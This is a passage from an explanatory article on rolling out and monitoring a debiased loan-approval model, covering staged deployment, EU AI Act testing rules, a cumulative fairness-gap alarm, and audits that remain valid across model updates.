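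The lender can next use the debiased model for a random 10% of applications, then half, then all. With 50,000 applications a year, 10% is 5,000, enough to measure churn to within about 1 percentage point. If live churn is 20% rather than the 15% predicted from the tests, the lender can stop and find out why.

The early stages should be short, because the remaining applicants still get decisions from the biased model. The first stage is mainly useful for finding technical faults and unexpected changes in acceptance rates.

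A European lender can't assume this counts as exempt testing. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but Schnurr notes that this exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. A separate provision allows such tests for high-risk systems, under its own conditions.

### Step 5: keep monitoring

A debiased model can become unfair again if the applicants change or a developer retrains it. Narla tested a monitor that keeps a running total across periods instead of judging each one separately. Each period, it adds the part of the fairness gap above 11 points (a 10-point limit plus 1 point of slack), and it raises an alarm once the total exceeds 10 points.

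If the gap is 15 points every month, for example, the total rises by 4 points a month and the alarm goes off in the third month. A single month at 15 points won't trigger it. The monitor also won't flag a steady gap of 10 points, so a lender that promised near-parity would need a stricter limit. Narla tested it only on simulated changes, so there is no evidence yet of how many false alarms it would raise in practice.

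The lender should also keep running the old model for a while without using its decisions. If churn between the two models suddenly rises, something has changed in the data or in one of the systems, even if the gap between groups is still small.

### When the model changes during the audit

A model update can make an audit out of date before the audit ends. Upstart updated its model during its audit, so the monitors had to recommend a new search for a fairer alternative.

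One earlier solution, by Yan and Zhang, prohibited the owner from changing the model's predictions on the audited cases. Ajarra and Basu object that this prevents almost any useful update, because a model that has to repeat all those predictions will be nearly the same model. They propose that the owner tell the auditor which models it might switch to. The auditor uses a sample of the current model's decisions to estimate its demographic parity gap, then looks for models on the owner's list with the same gap. The owner can switch to one of those without invalidating the audit's finding about fairness.

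An auditor can provably find all such models, within a chosen margin of error, if the set of possible models is finite. This guarantee doesn't hold for every infinite set. A lender could therefore submit ten specific versions for advance approval, but it might not get the same guarantee for any neural network it trains in future.

Such an approval covers only the gap between groups. For the lender with 1,000 applicants, the debiased models with 152 and 440 flips both reach exact parity, so an auditor who checked only parity would allow a switch from one to the other. The experts who reviewed the 152 flips would not have seen many of the decisions that the 440-flip model changes.
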